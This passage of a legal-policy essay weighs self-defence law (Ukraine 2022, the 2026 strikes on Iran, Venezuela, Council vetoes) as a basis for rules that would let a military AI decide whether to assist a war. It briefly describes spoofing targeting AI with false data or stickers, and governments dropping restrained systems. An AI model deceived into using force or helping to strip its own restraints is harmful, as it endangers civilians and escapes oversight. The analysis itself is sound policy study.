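The states that helped Ukraine did not need a resolution either, because collective self-defence allows one state to use force to defend another. In the Nicaragua case, the Court required the victim to declare that it was under attack and to ask for help. Ukraine did both publicly and at once. El Salvador, the state in that case, made its declaration only in 1984, years after the United States began acting on its behalf.

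Most of Ukraine's supporters sent weapons, money and intelligence in 2022 and kept their own troops out of the fighting. Lawyers disagree about whether sending weapons into a war is a use of force. If it is, collective self-defence covers it, and if it isn't, the supplier needs no exception to the ban on force. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state that only provides arms has not committed an armed attack, so by that reasoning Germany did not give Russia a right to strike German factories when it sent howitzers to Ukraine.

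An AI that schedules freight has to know which side is defending itself, because the cargo alone doesn't show whether a shipment is lawful. For example, it is lawful to send shells to Ukraine but not to send the same shells to Russia. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* points out that states such as North Korea act unlawfully when they support Russia's war.

### Russia's letter of 24 February 2022

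On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, its ambassador sent the UN Secretary-General a speech by Vladimir Putin as notice that Russia was acting in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Putin said that NATO's expansion threatened Russia and that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas, its eastern region. He also relied on treaties with the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, which Russian-backed separatists had set up there. Russia had recognised both as states three days earlier, and their leaders had then asked for help.

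An AI that checked only for the formal steps of a self-defence claim would have helped plan the invasion, because the claim looks quite complete on paper. Somebody declared that an attack had taken place and requested assistance, a treaty provided for that assistance, and a permanent member reported its response to the UN the same day.

The claim fails on substance. The two republics were parts of Ukraine, so Russia was defending them against their own country's government. Even if they had been states under attack, that could hardly explain why Russian columns were advancing on Kyiv, about 600 km from Donetsk. The Court's remark about the distant airports Uganda seized applies here too.

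A program could have rejected the claim simply by checking UN membership, because Article 51 covers an attack on a UN member and neither republic was one. But a program that required membership would also have refused to help defend South Korea in 1950, and would refuse to help defend Kosovo or Taiwan today. Many lawyers think that a state outside the UN still has a right of self-defence under customary law.

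### Attacks that have not happened yet

Read literally, "if an armed attack occurs" means a state must wait for the attack, but many governments and scholars think a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada until a British force destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means", with no moment for deliberation.

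Roscini says it is debated whether customary law still contains a right to use force in self-defence before an attack occurs. If it does, he argues, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that the victim has no time for an alternative. In his view, there is no basis for using force against a merely possible attack. The United States took a similar position in 1981, after Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. It joined a unanimous Security Council in condemning the raid and, according to Just Security, said that the capacity to destroy another state does not by itself justify defensive force.

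Other lawyers interpret "imminent" more loosely, to mean that the defender is about to lose its last good chance to act. Wagenheim reported that when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister called the operation "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

On the strict reading, the test is how soon the enemy will attack, and an AI can look for evidence such as fuelled missiles or troops leaving their barracks. The loose reading depends instead on how soon defence will become impossible. To judge that, the AI would have to predict a foreign government's weapons programme and intentions, and almost everything it knew about them would come from its own government's intelligence services.

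The loose reading addresses a real problem, because a state that waits until an enemy's nuclear missile is ready may not survive. But the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* objects that the reasoning has no limit, since it applies to any state that a powerful neighbour thinks might become dangerous. That objection is decisive for an AI, which would need such a limit.

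### States that cannot stop armed groups

In the border incident between the invented states of Orland and Keld, Keld blamed the shelling on a militia outside its control. If that was true, Keld hasn't attacked anybody, but Orland's soldiers are dead and the guns that killed them are still on Keld's soil.

Under a doctrine held by the United States and several allies, Orland may strike the militia in Keld if Keld is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The American government told the Council in September 2014 that it was bombing the Islamic State group in Syria on this basis, at Iraq's request. It had strong evidence that Syria was not stopping the group, which was running whole cities the Syrian government had lost, but whether the doctrine is lawful is still contested. In the Armed Activities case, the International Court of Justice expressly left open whether a state may defend itself against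 large-scale attacks by irregular forces that no state directs.

An AI that rejects the doctrine can't help Orland against the militia unless Keld consents or the Council acts. If it accepts the doctrine, it has to judge whether Keld's government is willing and able to act against the militia, and Orland's generals will supply most of the evidence. It could at least ask whether Orland had demanded action from Keld and given it time to respond, and whether the target belongs to the militia rather than Keld's army.

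### The American and Israeli case for striking Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Center for International Policy, American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of nuclear talks in Geneva two days earlier and agreed to continue.

American officials then gave several justifications. Michael Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, told the Council that day that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon (Agence France-Presse, *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'*, 2026). Just Security notes that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, seemed to suggest that Iran would have hit American forces in response to an Israeli attack, and then walked the statement back. In a report to Congress, the White House (2026) cited the protection of American forces and the homeland, vital national interests, and the collective self-defence of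 allies, including Israel.

Waltz signed the formal notice, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), ten days after the strikes began. He described the campaign as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and said the United States was defending both itself and Israel. He listed Iranian misdeeds going back to the 1979 embassy hostage-taking, cited more than a hundred attacks on American personnel by Iran and its partners between 2021 and 2024, and wrote that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. He named no armed attack by Iran between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the start of the strikes on 28 February.

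Waltz addressed the letter to the president of the Security Council. Members hold that post in turn for a month each, and Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK’s self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026) shows that Waltz held it in March.

*The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) describes a letter that Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, sent on the same day. In it, he also claimed an ongoing armed conflict, citing Iran's missile attacks on Israel and its support for armed groups. He argued that without immediate action, Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have reached a stage at which Israel could no longer defend itself effectively.

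The fullest American argument came from Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, on 21 April. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) noticed that the department posted it online without sending it to the press. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), Rubinstein expressly did not rely on an imminent attack. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

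1. Iran attacked the United States and Israel for years, directly and through armed groups.
2. An armed conflict was therefore under way by June 2025 at the latest.
3. The ceasefire that month paused the conflict without ending it.
4. In an ongoing conflict, a state doesn't have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.
5. So the February strikes needed no new justification, though they would pass if tested.

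The critic in Just Security, who once helped to draft such letters for the American government, disputes nearly every step of the argument. Under the Nicaragua judgment, the critic argues, arming Hamas or the Houthis does not make their attacks attributable to Iran. Iran fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, but both barrages followed Israeli attacks. On the ceasefire, the critic points out that President Trump announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and that in October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended.

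The argument depends on step 4, which is its weakest claim. Rubinstein supports it with a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan. But Egan was talking about armed groups, and he said only that a state already acting in lawful self-defence need not prove imminence again before every strike. He did not say that necessity and proportionality stop applying. Rubinstein also confuses the law on starting wars with the law on fighting them. As the same critic points out, Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, yet few would argue that this made the 2022 invasion lawful.

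The strikes have serious defenders. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired army officer, also bases his case on a long-standing armed conflict. His *America is fighting a war that Iran chose* (2026) adds that the government may be unable to answer doubts about imminence without releasing classified information. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) cites the *Caroline* case and the Pentagon's manual, which recognises a right to act against imminent attacks. Rubinstein himself makes the best practical argument, that the last chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has the weapon.

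Most scholars disagreed, including some who accept anticipatory self-defence. Roscini lists Michael Schmitt, a leading American scholar of the law of war, among those who accept it. Yet the Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026), published four days before the war, quotes Schmitt's argument, from a recent co-written article, that any American strike in the circumstances at the time would violate the ban on force. Yuval Shany, an Israeli law professor, told The Times of Israel that the ceasefires with Hamas and Hezbollah weakened the claim of an ongoing conflict.

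The critics have the better case. The self-defence argument requires either an imminent attack, which the legal adviser declined to claim, or a theory that a government may resume a war at any time if the war began lawfully. Iran also says it was defending itself in June 2025, so it could have used the same theory to strike first in February.

An AI asked to plan the strikes could not have properly weighed any of this, because its government did not publish the full argument until 52 days after the bombing began. It could have asked which armed attack the strikes were responding to and when that attack happened, a question Ukraine could have answered on the first morning of Russia's invasion.

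### Four ways to screen a claim

A designer who wants to keep the self-defence exception without relying only on the government's claim of self-defence could add a condition to it. The four conditions below are hypothetical examples for analysis.

| Condition | What it admits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The government has reported to the Council | Anyone who sends a letter, including Russia in 2022 | Secret operations, and honest defenders who haven't written yet |
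| An attack is visible on the defender's territory | Ukraine in 2022, Qatar in 2026, and staged attacks | Attacks on ships, embassies and troops abroad; imminent attacks |
| The Council has taken no measure that ends the right | Nearly every claim | A defender under a binding ceasefire order |
| An independent body has confirmed the facts | Claims that outsiders could check | Almost every defender in the first days |

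A filed report is the easiest condition to check and the easiest to satisfy. Russia filed on the day it invaded, while the United States took ten days. After Iran began firing on the Gulf states in response to the American and Israeli strikes, Qatar sent at least nine letters, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026). An AI cannot distinguish these governments by whether, or how often, they reported. The requirement still has some use, because it commits a government to a public account that others can challenge. Critics of the Iran war could point to the lack of an armed attack because Waltz had put his reasons in writing.

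Requiring a visible attack is a much more effective test. It would have accepted Ukraine's claim of self-defence and rejected Russia's, since nobody had invaded Russia. But it would also exclude attacks that the law may recognise, such as the mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts* at sea. Governments can also fake an attack. In November 1939 the Soviet Union claimed that Finnish artillery had shelled the border village of Mainila and killed Soviet soldiers. It invaded Finland four days later, and historians generally think that the Soviets fired the shells themselves.

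The condition also needs a time limit, because otherwise the Iranian missiles that visibly hit Israel in June 2025 would still have satisfied it in February 2026. With a limit of thirty days, the AI would have declined to help on the morning of 28 February 2026. But Iran soon fired back, and its missiles hit Israel and the Gulf, which would have satisfied the condition again. A government could therefore use human planners to start a war and bring in the AI that evening, when the retaliation arrives. One contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) makes the legal point that nobody can judge a use of force without considering the force that came before it. So the AI would have to ask who struck first, and keep its own record of what its government did that morning.

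Collective self-defence creates the same loophole. Council resolution 2817, adopted on 11 March, affirmed the right of self-defence against Iran's "deplorable armed attacks" on Arab states (quoted in Center for Israel Education, 2026). Qatar's AI could rely on that affirmation. If Qatar asked for American help, an American AI could perhaps help shoot down drones over Doha or hit the launchers that fired them, but it should not treat the request as a reason to resume bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

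Checking whether a Council measure has ended the right of self-defence would exclude very little. The check would never constrain a permanent member willing to use its veto, and when it does constrain somebody, it may be the wrong party. In 1991 the Council banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia, and the ban still applied to Bosnia after it became independent and came under attack. The Bosnian Serbs had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment, and Bosnia argued that the embargo denied it the means to defend itself. An AI that took the embargo as ending Bosnia's right would have made things worse. It is safer to treat the right as ended only by an order to stop fighting, and perhaps only while the attacker obeys it too.

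An independent finding would be the best protection if it came in time. The Court's judgment on the oil platforms came fifteen years after the second American attack. The General Assembly and the Court moved faster over Ukraine in 2022, but still took days or weeks. Some outside evidence exists before an attack. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had been publishing daily reports on the Donbas for years when Putin alleged genocide there. In February 2026, shortly before the attack on Iran, the Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week, which bears directly on whether force was necessary. An AI could use such evidence to reject a claim without requiring outside confirmation before it accepts one.

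A combination of conditions would work better than any single one. The AI could require a recent, dated attack on the territory or forces of the state it is defending, check that its own side didn't strike first, and look for outside evidence against the claim of self-defence. On the first day of each conflict, an AI applying these conditions would have helped Ukraine in 2022 and Qatar in 2026, and declined to help Russia, the United States and Israel. It would also have declined to help Israel in June 1967, when Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel struck first and destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence often cite this attack as their best example, and anyone who finds them convincing will think these conditions are too strict.

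### When there is no time to ask

The target of a missile may have only a few minutes to respond, and the Security Council needs hours just to meet. Any rule that makes the AI wait for an outside decision will therefore stop it from acting in time against a surprise attack.

Only some decisions are that urgent. Shooting down a missile over one's own city does not involve force on another state's territory, so a designer can exempt it from the restraint. Israel's Iron Dome, which Roscini cites as an example of a partly autonomous system already in use, does this. Firing back at the launcher is less urgent, and striking the enemy's factories or leaders is less urgent still.

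Roscini's legal analysis suggests a similar division. He thinks AI may be useful for detecting an incoming attack, but that necessity and proportionality depend so heavily on context that they would be very hard to code. The most urgent decisions depend mostly on detection, so an AI could help to stop an attack in progress on the evidence of its sensors, and require more evidence as the response moves further from the attack in time, distance and purpose. In the Orland case, it would help to silence the guns at once, but would require proof of a continuing threat before helping to plan a buffer zone.

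A government that spends weeks choosing when to launch a surprise attack can't claim it had no time to show somebody its evidence. Just Security cites reports that the Trump administration delayed an earlier attack on Iran because its defences against retaliation weren't ready, and that the chance to kill Iran's supreme leader determined the eventual date.

However, an AI that reacts quickly to faulty sensor readings may start a war. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* begins with the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Its crew had heard nothing from Moscow for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because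 he didn't believe they were under attack. A program that required a visible attack before launching could have mistaken the explosions around the hull for one.

An enemy can also cause the error on purpose. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, describes how somebody could feed a system false data or put stickers on a civilian object so that the software mistakes it for a military one. He asks whether a state breaks Article 2(4) when its AI uses force that nobody intended. Even if it does not, the people the force is used against may well treat it as an attack and defend themselves.

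Leys is more hopeful than this suggests. He argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could make states comply better with the law on resort to force, and he considers swarms that can survive a first strike. Arkhipov's crewmates had to decide while they feared for their lives, but an uncrewed boat can wait to be hit before it fires, so nobody dies if its software wrongly predicts an attack. Waiting is not an option when the AI is guarding a city, or when the first strike would destroy the force that has to respond.

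## Why the Council does not condemn its permanent members: Ukraine 2022 and Iran 2026

The condemnation rule spares an AI from judging who attacked whom, but it restrains only the governments that the Security Council is willing and able to condemn. The Council did not condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It also did not condemn the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026, though it condemned Iran eleven days after that attack began.

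### Which states the Council has blamed

The Council rarely blames anyone for a war. In June 1967 the British government told Parliament that the Council had never judged that an act of aggression had taken place (Hansard, 1967). Since the 1970s the Council has condemned "aggression" in several resolutions, many of them about southern Africa, but it avoids the formal finding under Article 39. It has found a "breach of the peace" in four wars.

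| Year | State | What the Council found or condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | North Korea | A breach of the peace, for attacking South Korea |
| 1976 | South Africa | "Aggression" against Angola |
| 1977 | Southern Rhodesia | "Acts of aggression" against Mozambique |
| 1982 | Argentina | A breach of the peace in the Falkland Islands |
| 1985 | Israel | An "act of armed aggression", for an air raid on Tunisia |
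| 1990 | Iraq | A breach of the peace, for invading Kuwait |

The fourth breach of the peace was the Iran-Iraq war, and the Council's 1987 finding blamed neither side. None of the states in the table is a permanent member. The United States, a permanent member, protects Israel, but in 1985 it abstained and let the condemnation pass.

The Council came close to condemning a permanent member in 1964. On 28 March, British aircraft bombed a fort at Harib in Yemen in retaliation for Yemeni raids on a neighbouring territory that Britain protected. The Council adopted resolution 188 on 9 April by nine votes to none, with Britain and the United States abstaining (UN Security Council, *Resolution 188 (1964)*, 1966). In it, the Council condemned reprisals in general but wrote only that it "deplores the British military action at Harib".

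Diplomats treat "deplores" as milder than "condemns", and resolution 188 uses both words in consecutive paragraphs, so its drafters presumably intended the difference. Yet the UN library's entry for the draft, *Joint draft resolution* (United Nations, 1964), describes it as "condemning British military action". That reading is reasonable, because the Council condemned reprisals while dealing with a complaint about one. An AI that accepted it would have refused to help Britain with the Harib raid, but only from 9 April, twelve days after the bombing.

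The Council treated France more mildly in July 1961, when French troops were fighting Tunisians around the naval base at Bizerte. In resolution 164 it called for an immediate ceasefire and for all forces to return to their original positions, without blaming either side. France did not take part in the vote.

The Council has therefore sometimes criticised a permanent member's use of force. But Britain and France could each have vetoed these resolutions and chose not to. Every permanent member that was determined to block a condemnation of its own war has succeeded.

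### Why a party to a war may vote on it

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", so that no state acts as a judge in its own case. But this duty covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a paragraph on settling local disputes through regional organisations. A permanent member can therefore still veto any decision under Chapter VII, even if it is a party to the dispute. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) adds that the duty applies only if the decision is not procedural, a dispute exists, and the Council member is a party to it.

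At Yalta in February 1945, the great powers agreed that the Council could discuss their disputes and recommend solutions without their consent, but could not take enforcement action against them.

Members have rarely observed even this limited duty. Security Council Report found only six that ever did so, openly or by implication. France and Britain were the only permanent members among them, in 1946 and 1947. The dispute between India and Pakistan is the only one in which both parties consistently abstained while they sat on the Council. The last such abstention was Argentina's in June 1960, when the Council dealt with the kidnapping of the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Argentina.

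Since then the duty to abstain has largely lapsed. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) places the draft within Chapter VI, yet no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Two years later Ukraine, by then an elected member, told the Council that ignoring Article 27(3) was "a disgrace". The permanent members have little reason to revive the duty, since each may one day want to vote on a dispute of its own.

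### The drafts on Ukraine

Albania and the United States circulated a draft resolution on the day Russia invaded. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes a version in which the Council, acting under Chapter VII, would have condemned the invasion and determined that Russia had committed acts of aggression. China preferred a text under Chapter VI. Shortly before the vote on 25 February, the sponsors took out the reference to Chapter VII and changed "condemns" to "deplores".

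The changes helped persuade China to abstain rather than cast a veto, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022). Eleven members voted in favour and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, but Russia's veto defeated the text, which 81 states had co-sponsored. Afterwards the British ambassador rejected Russia's claim to be defending itself, saying that "its only act of self-defence is the vote they've cast against the resolution" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*).

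The sponsors had also brought the draft closer to falling under Article 27(3) by softening it. If Russia had abstained, the Council would have adopted the text with eleven votes in favour and none against. After the vote, Norway's ambassador said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained. But Security Council Report's study of past practice shows that a member has to raise the point before the vote. The Russian ambassador was also the Council's president that month, so any ruling would have started with him.

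Russia could have given a respectable technical defense of its right to vote. Trahan notes in *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* that there was a controversy over whether Chapter VI or Chapter VII applied, because the draft invoked neither. In the draft, the Council would also have "decided" that Russia must stop using force at once, which sounds more like an order under Chapter VII than a proposal for peaceful settlement. Nobody made Russia give this defense, so its veto stood without any argument about whether it was allowed to vote.

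The Council did adopt one resolution on Ukraine that February, which called for the General Assembly to meet about the war. Russia could not veto it because it was procedural. An AI looking for a condemnation would not have found one in that resolution.

On 30 September 2022, the day Russia held a ceremony to annex four Ukrainian regions, Albania and the United States proposed another draft resolution, which demanded that Russia reverse the annexation and withdraw all its troops from Ukraine. Ten members supported it, four abstained (Brazil, China, Gabon and India) and Russia vetoed it, as UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council resolution condemning attempted annexation of Ukraine regions* reports.

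### A resolution that named no aggressor

The Council did not adopt a resolution about the war itself until 24 February 2025, three years after the invasion began. The United States drafted *Resolution 2774 (2025)* (2025), and its operative text is one sentence, in which the Council "implores a swift end to the conflict" and urges a lasting peace. In the preamble, the Council mourns the loss of life in the "Russian Federation-Ukraine conflict", a phrase that does not indicate which country invaded the other.

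Britain told the Council there could be "no equivalence" between Russia and Ukraine and proposed amendments on behalf of the Council's European members. France said the amendments were meant to recall that there was an aggressor and a state that had suffered aggression. Russia vetoed two of them (Security Council Report, 2026), and the rest failed for lack of votes. Resolution 2774 then passed with ten votes, while Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia abstained. Panama's representative voted for it but said that "its silence speaks more eloquently than its words", according to the United Nations' *With 10 Votes in Favour, 5 Abstentions, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2774* (2025).

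Resolution 2774 would not have stopped a Russian AI that followed the condemnation rule, because the Council only implored both sides, and the rule requires a condemnation or a demand. If a designer had loosened the rule so that imploring counted, the AI would have stopped helping Russia, but Ukraine's AI would have stopped helping Ukraine too. In a war of conquest, stopping both favours the invader because it already holds the land.

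### Two votes on 11 March 2026

By 11 March Iran had answered the American and Israeli strikes with attacks on Israel and on the Gulf states and Jordan, several of which host American bases. The Council voted on two drafts at one meeting that day.

Bahrain tabled the first draft resolution, adopted as the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, with 135 co-sponsors. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. The resolution condemned "in the strongest terms" Iran's attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, and demanded that they stop immediately. It also condemned Iranian threats to close the Strait of Hormuz. It did not mention the strikes on Iran or Iran's attacks on Israel.

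Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "manifest injustice" against the main victim of the war, according to Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026). Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, warned that the governments that had started the war could use the text to continue it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the United States and Israel must stop their attacks. He supported the Gulf states' concerns and did not veto the resolution, but he objected that it left out the root cause of the conflict. He made the same objection to the Hormuz draft in April.

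The Council determined that Iran's attacks were a "breach of international law" and a serious threat to international peace. An AI could easily misread the first phrase as "breach of the peace", which is a different finding, made under Article 39. The Council didn't mention Chapter VII either. If the resolution fell under Chapter VI, Bahrain arguably should have abstained as a party to the dispute. The draft would still have passed with twelve votes, or with eleven if the United States had also abstained.

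Russia then introduced its own draft, which urged "all parties" to stop their military activities at once without naming any of them. *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (Mishra, 2026) reports four votes in favour (China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia), two against (Latvia and the United States) and nine abstentions.

The draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed however the United States voted. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, incorrectly reported that the United States had vetoed it. A Russian humanitarian draft on Ukraine also failed for lack of votes in March 2022. Only Russia and China voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Ukraine*.

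A veto shows that one government blocked what at least nine others wanted, but in the March 2026 vote eleven of the fifteen members declined to support even a mild appeal that would have covered the American and Israeli strikes. Their reasons did not all concern the war on Iran. Latvia agreed with the draft's stated values but refused to support them in a text from Russia, which it said was violating them daily in Ukraine. Mishra's report gives no reasons for the nine abstentions, so counting them as approval of the strikes would be a mistake.

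An AI that learned about the vote from newspapers might not know any of this. If it treated every reported veto as evidence that the Council would otherwise have acted, it would wrongly conclude that the United States alone had prevented a call for a ceasefire.

### Venezuela and the missing draft

The Council's response to the American operation in Venezuela was weaker still. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them out of the country. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says analysts widely regard the operation as a violation of the Charter. The Council held an emergency meeting on 5 January, at Colombia's request. A month later no member had proposed a resolution, a statement or a follow-up meeting.

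Russia had made one attempt before the operation, in October 2025, when it circulated a draft statement calling for restraint. American forces were then gathering in the Caribbean and attacking boats that Washington accused of smuggling drugs. The draft apparently named neither Venezuela nor the United States. Many members could have accepted it, but the United States opposed any statement, and Russia withdrew the draft.

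The Council at least voted on older American interventions. After the invasion of Grenada in 1983, three non-aligned members (Guyana, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe) tabled a draft calling it a flagrant violation of international law, and the United States vetoed it. Seven non-aligned members did the same after the invasion of Panama in 1989, and Britain and France joined the American veto. Four months before that invasion, Panama's foreign minister had warned the Council that the Charter's guarantees would depend on the "unilateral whims" of a state strong enough to impose its will.

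The silence over Venezuela is partly explained by the veto, which everyone could predict. But a predictable veto did not stop states from sponsoring draft resolutions in 1983 or 1989, or over Ukraine in 2022. By 2026 most of the possible sponsors also had something to lose. Analysts told Security Council Report that some European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine. Colombia called the operation a grave violation of Venezuela's sovereignty, but its president was trying to repair his relations with Donald Trump. China and Russia were unlikely to act unless Venezuela asked them to, and Venezuela now had to deal with Washington.

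France told the Council that the operation violated the principle of not using force, and that violations by permanent members undermine "the very foundations of the international order", but these statements do not count under the condemnation rule.

### The condemnation rule in each war

The results below assume that each government's armed forces used an AI that followed the condemnation rule. The last column shows the results under a possible fix to that rule, in which the AI ignores the negative vote of the state whose operation is under discussion, as if the duty to abstain applied to every draft.

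| Operation | What happened in the Council | Condemnation rule | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Grenada, 1983 | American veto of a critical draft | Help | Decline |
| United States in Panama, 1989 | American, British and French vetoes | Help | Help |
| Russia in Ukraine, from 2022 | Russian vetoes; a plea for peace in 2025 | Help | Decline from 25 February 2022 |
| United States in Venezuela, 2026 | No draft on the operation | Help | Help |
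| United States and Israel against Iran, 2026 | No condemnation; Russian draft received four votes | Help | Help |
| Iran against the Gulf states and Jordan, 2026 | Condemned, with a demand to stop | Decline from 11 March | Decline from 11 March |
| Iran against Israel, 2026 | No condemnation | Help | Help |

The rule would have stopped Iran's AI from helping with some of Iran's attacks, but it would never have stopped the Russian and American AIs from helping with their countries' attacks. It would not have restricted Iran's AI at all for the first eleven days. After that, Iran's AI could still have helped to fire missiles at Israel, because the Council's demand covered only attacks on the seven Arab states and threats to neighbours and shipping.

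Attacks on American bases in those states are a harder case. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) records that Iran told the Council in the summer that it aimed only at American facilities. Bahrain denied that Iran had aimed only at military targets, and counted 808 attacks on its territory since the war began. Even if Iran's account is true, the AI should decline to assist, because the Council had condemned attacks "against the territories" of the states it listed, and a missile aimed at an American headquarters in Bahrain still lands in Bahrain.

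The repair would have worked well for Ukraine. It has some basis in the Charter, because Article 27(3) already contains the principle that a party should not judge its own case, though extending it to Chapter VII goes against the text. But it does nothing when the attacker's allies also cast vetoes, as they did over Panama, and it gives the AI no new information when nobody tables a draft. If governments knew that a vetoed draft could disable an army's software, a permanent member would also press much harder to keep drafts from reaching a vote, and the silence over Venezuela suggests that it would often succeed.

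### The restraint falls on everyone else

The companies that build the most capable AI models are mostly American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments are the most likely to have the best military systems. The condemnation rule would place almost no restraint on those systems. China could veto any condemnation of an attack on Taiwan, and the rule would then allow its AI to keep helping with the attack.

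The rule would also give permanent members influence over states that buy their technology. Suppose an American company sells Israel a planning system that follows the condemnation rule. The United States could veto a draft condemning an Israeli operation, or abstain and let it pass, as it did in 1985 when the Council condemned Israel's attack on Tunisia. Had Israel been using such a system then, the abstention would have shut down part of its military planning as well as embarrassing it.

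The authorization-only rule treats attackers more equally, because a permanent member can veto authorization for another state's war but can't authorize its own alone. Neither Russia in 2022 nor the United States in 2026 had Council authorization, so an AI following the rule would have declined to assist either of them. It would also have declined to help Ukraine defend itself.

A defender of the condemnation rule can reply that uneven restraint is better than none. Most states have no veto, and some of them start wars. The Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened and demanded a withdrawal. The rule would not have prevented the invasion, because the condemnation came after it began, but an Iraqi AI following the rule would have refused to help fortify Kuwait over the following months. The rule's failure to help Panama seems a poor reason to deny Kuwaitis that protection.

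The reply is right about individual cases. An AI should not help Iran bomb apartment blocks in Bahrain merely because the Council failed to condemn the bombing of Iran. But governments might not keep a restraint that they knew their strongest opponents could escape.

O'Connell (2024) argues in *What Remains of Law Against War* that since the Cold War the United States and its allies have promoted a two-tiered system of rules, in which members of the upper tier use force on thin legal grounds and condemn others for doing the same. In her view, this has weakened the law's "pull to compliance" for all states, including those in the lower tier. She quotes an Iraqi human rights lawyer who sees no legal difference between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and thirty years of American attacks on Iraq. Brazil voted for the draft resolution on Ukraine in February 2022, but its ambassador warned that calling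 the invasion "aggression" might downplay other attacks that had met no similar reaction.

These quotations show resentment, but its effect on decisions about war is harder to establish. Russia would probably have invaded Ukraine whatever the United States had done in Iraq. But O'Connell's argument applies more directly to software, because a government must choose to install a restraint and can usually remove it. Under the rule, an Iranian general's AI would have refused to help against Bahrain after 11 March 2026, while the American AI planned further strikes on Iran. He would almost certainly have switched to a system without the rule. Iran was still firing drones at Bahrain on 27 June, more than three months after the Council had demanded that it stop.

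The restraint could remain in place if the buyer could not remove it, for instance because the model ran on a foreign company's servers. But most such companies would be based in states that are permanent members, and their governments could order them to cut off a customer without waiting for a Council decision. A state that worried about this would avoid the system.

O'Connell proposes that influential states set an example by obeying the law. To do this through AI, the permanent members would have to accept a restraint that could stop their own wars before asking other states to accept one. The condemnation rule can't serve that purpose, because each of them could adopt it without giving anything up.

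## States and soldiers already bound to a Council mandate

Ireland has tied its armed forces to UN decisions since 1960. Under its "triple lock", the government cannot send more than twelve armed soldiers to join an international force unless the cabinet, the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and the United Nations have all approved. Ireland is probably the only state whose law requires UN approval for sending troops abroad, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bill to scrap UN approval on sending troops overseas*. The Irish government is now trying to remove most of that requirement.

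Individual soldiers have also tried to hold their governments to the Charter. A German major and a British air force doctor each refused orders that they believed would involve them in an illegal war in Iraq. A court acquitted the major, but a court martial sent the doctor to prison.

### What the Irish law requires

The triple lock got its name and its political importance after Irish voters rejected the EU's Nice Treaty in 2001, when the government wanted to reassure them about neutrality. The legal test was already in the Irish parliament's *Defence (Amendment) (No. 2) Act, 1960*, under which troops could join only a force "established by the Security Council or the General Assembly" to perform duties "of a police character".

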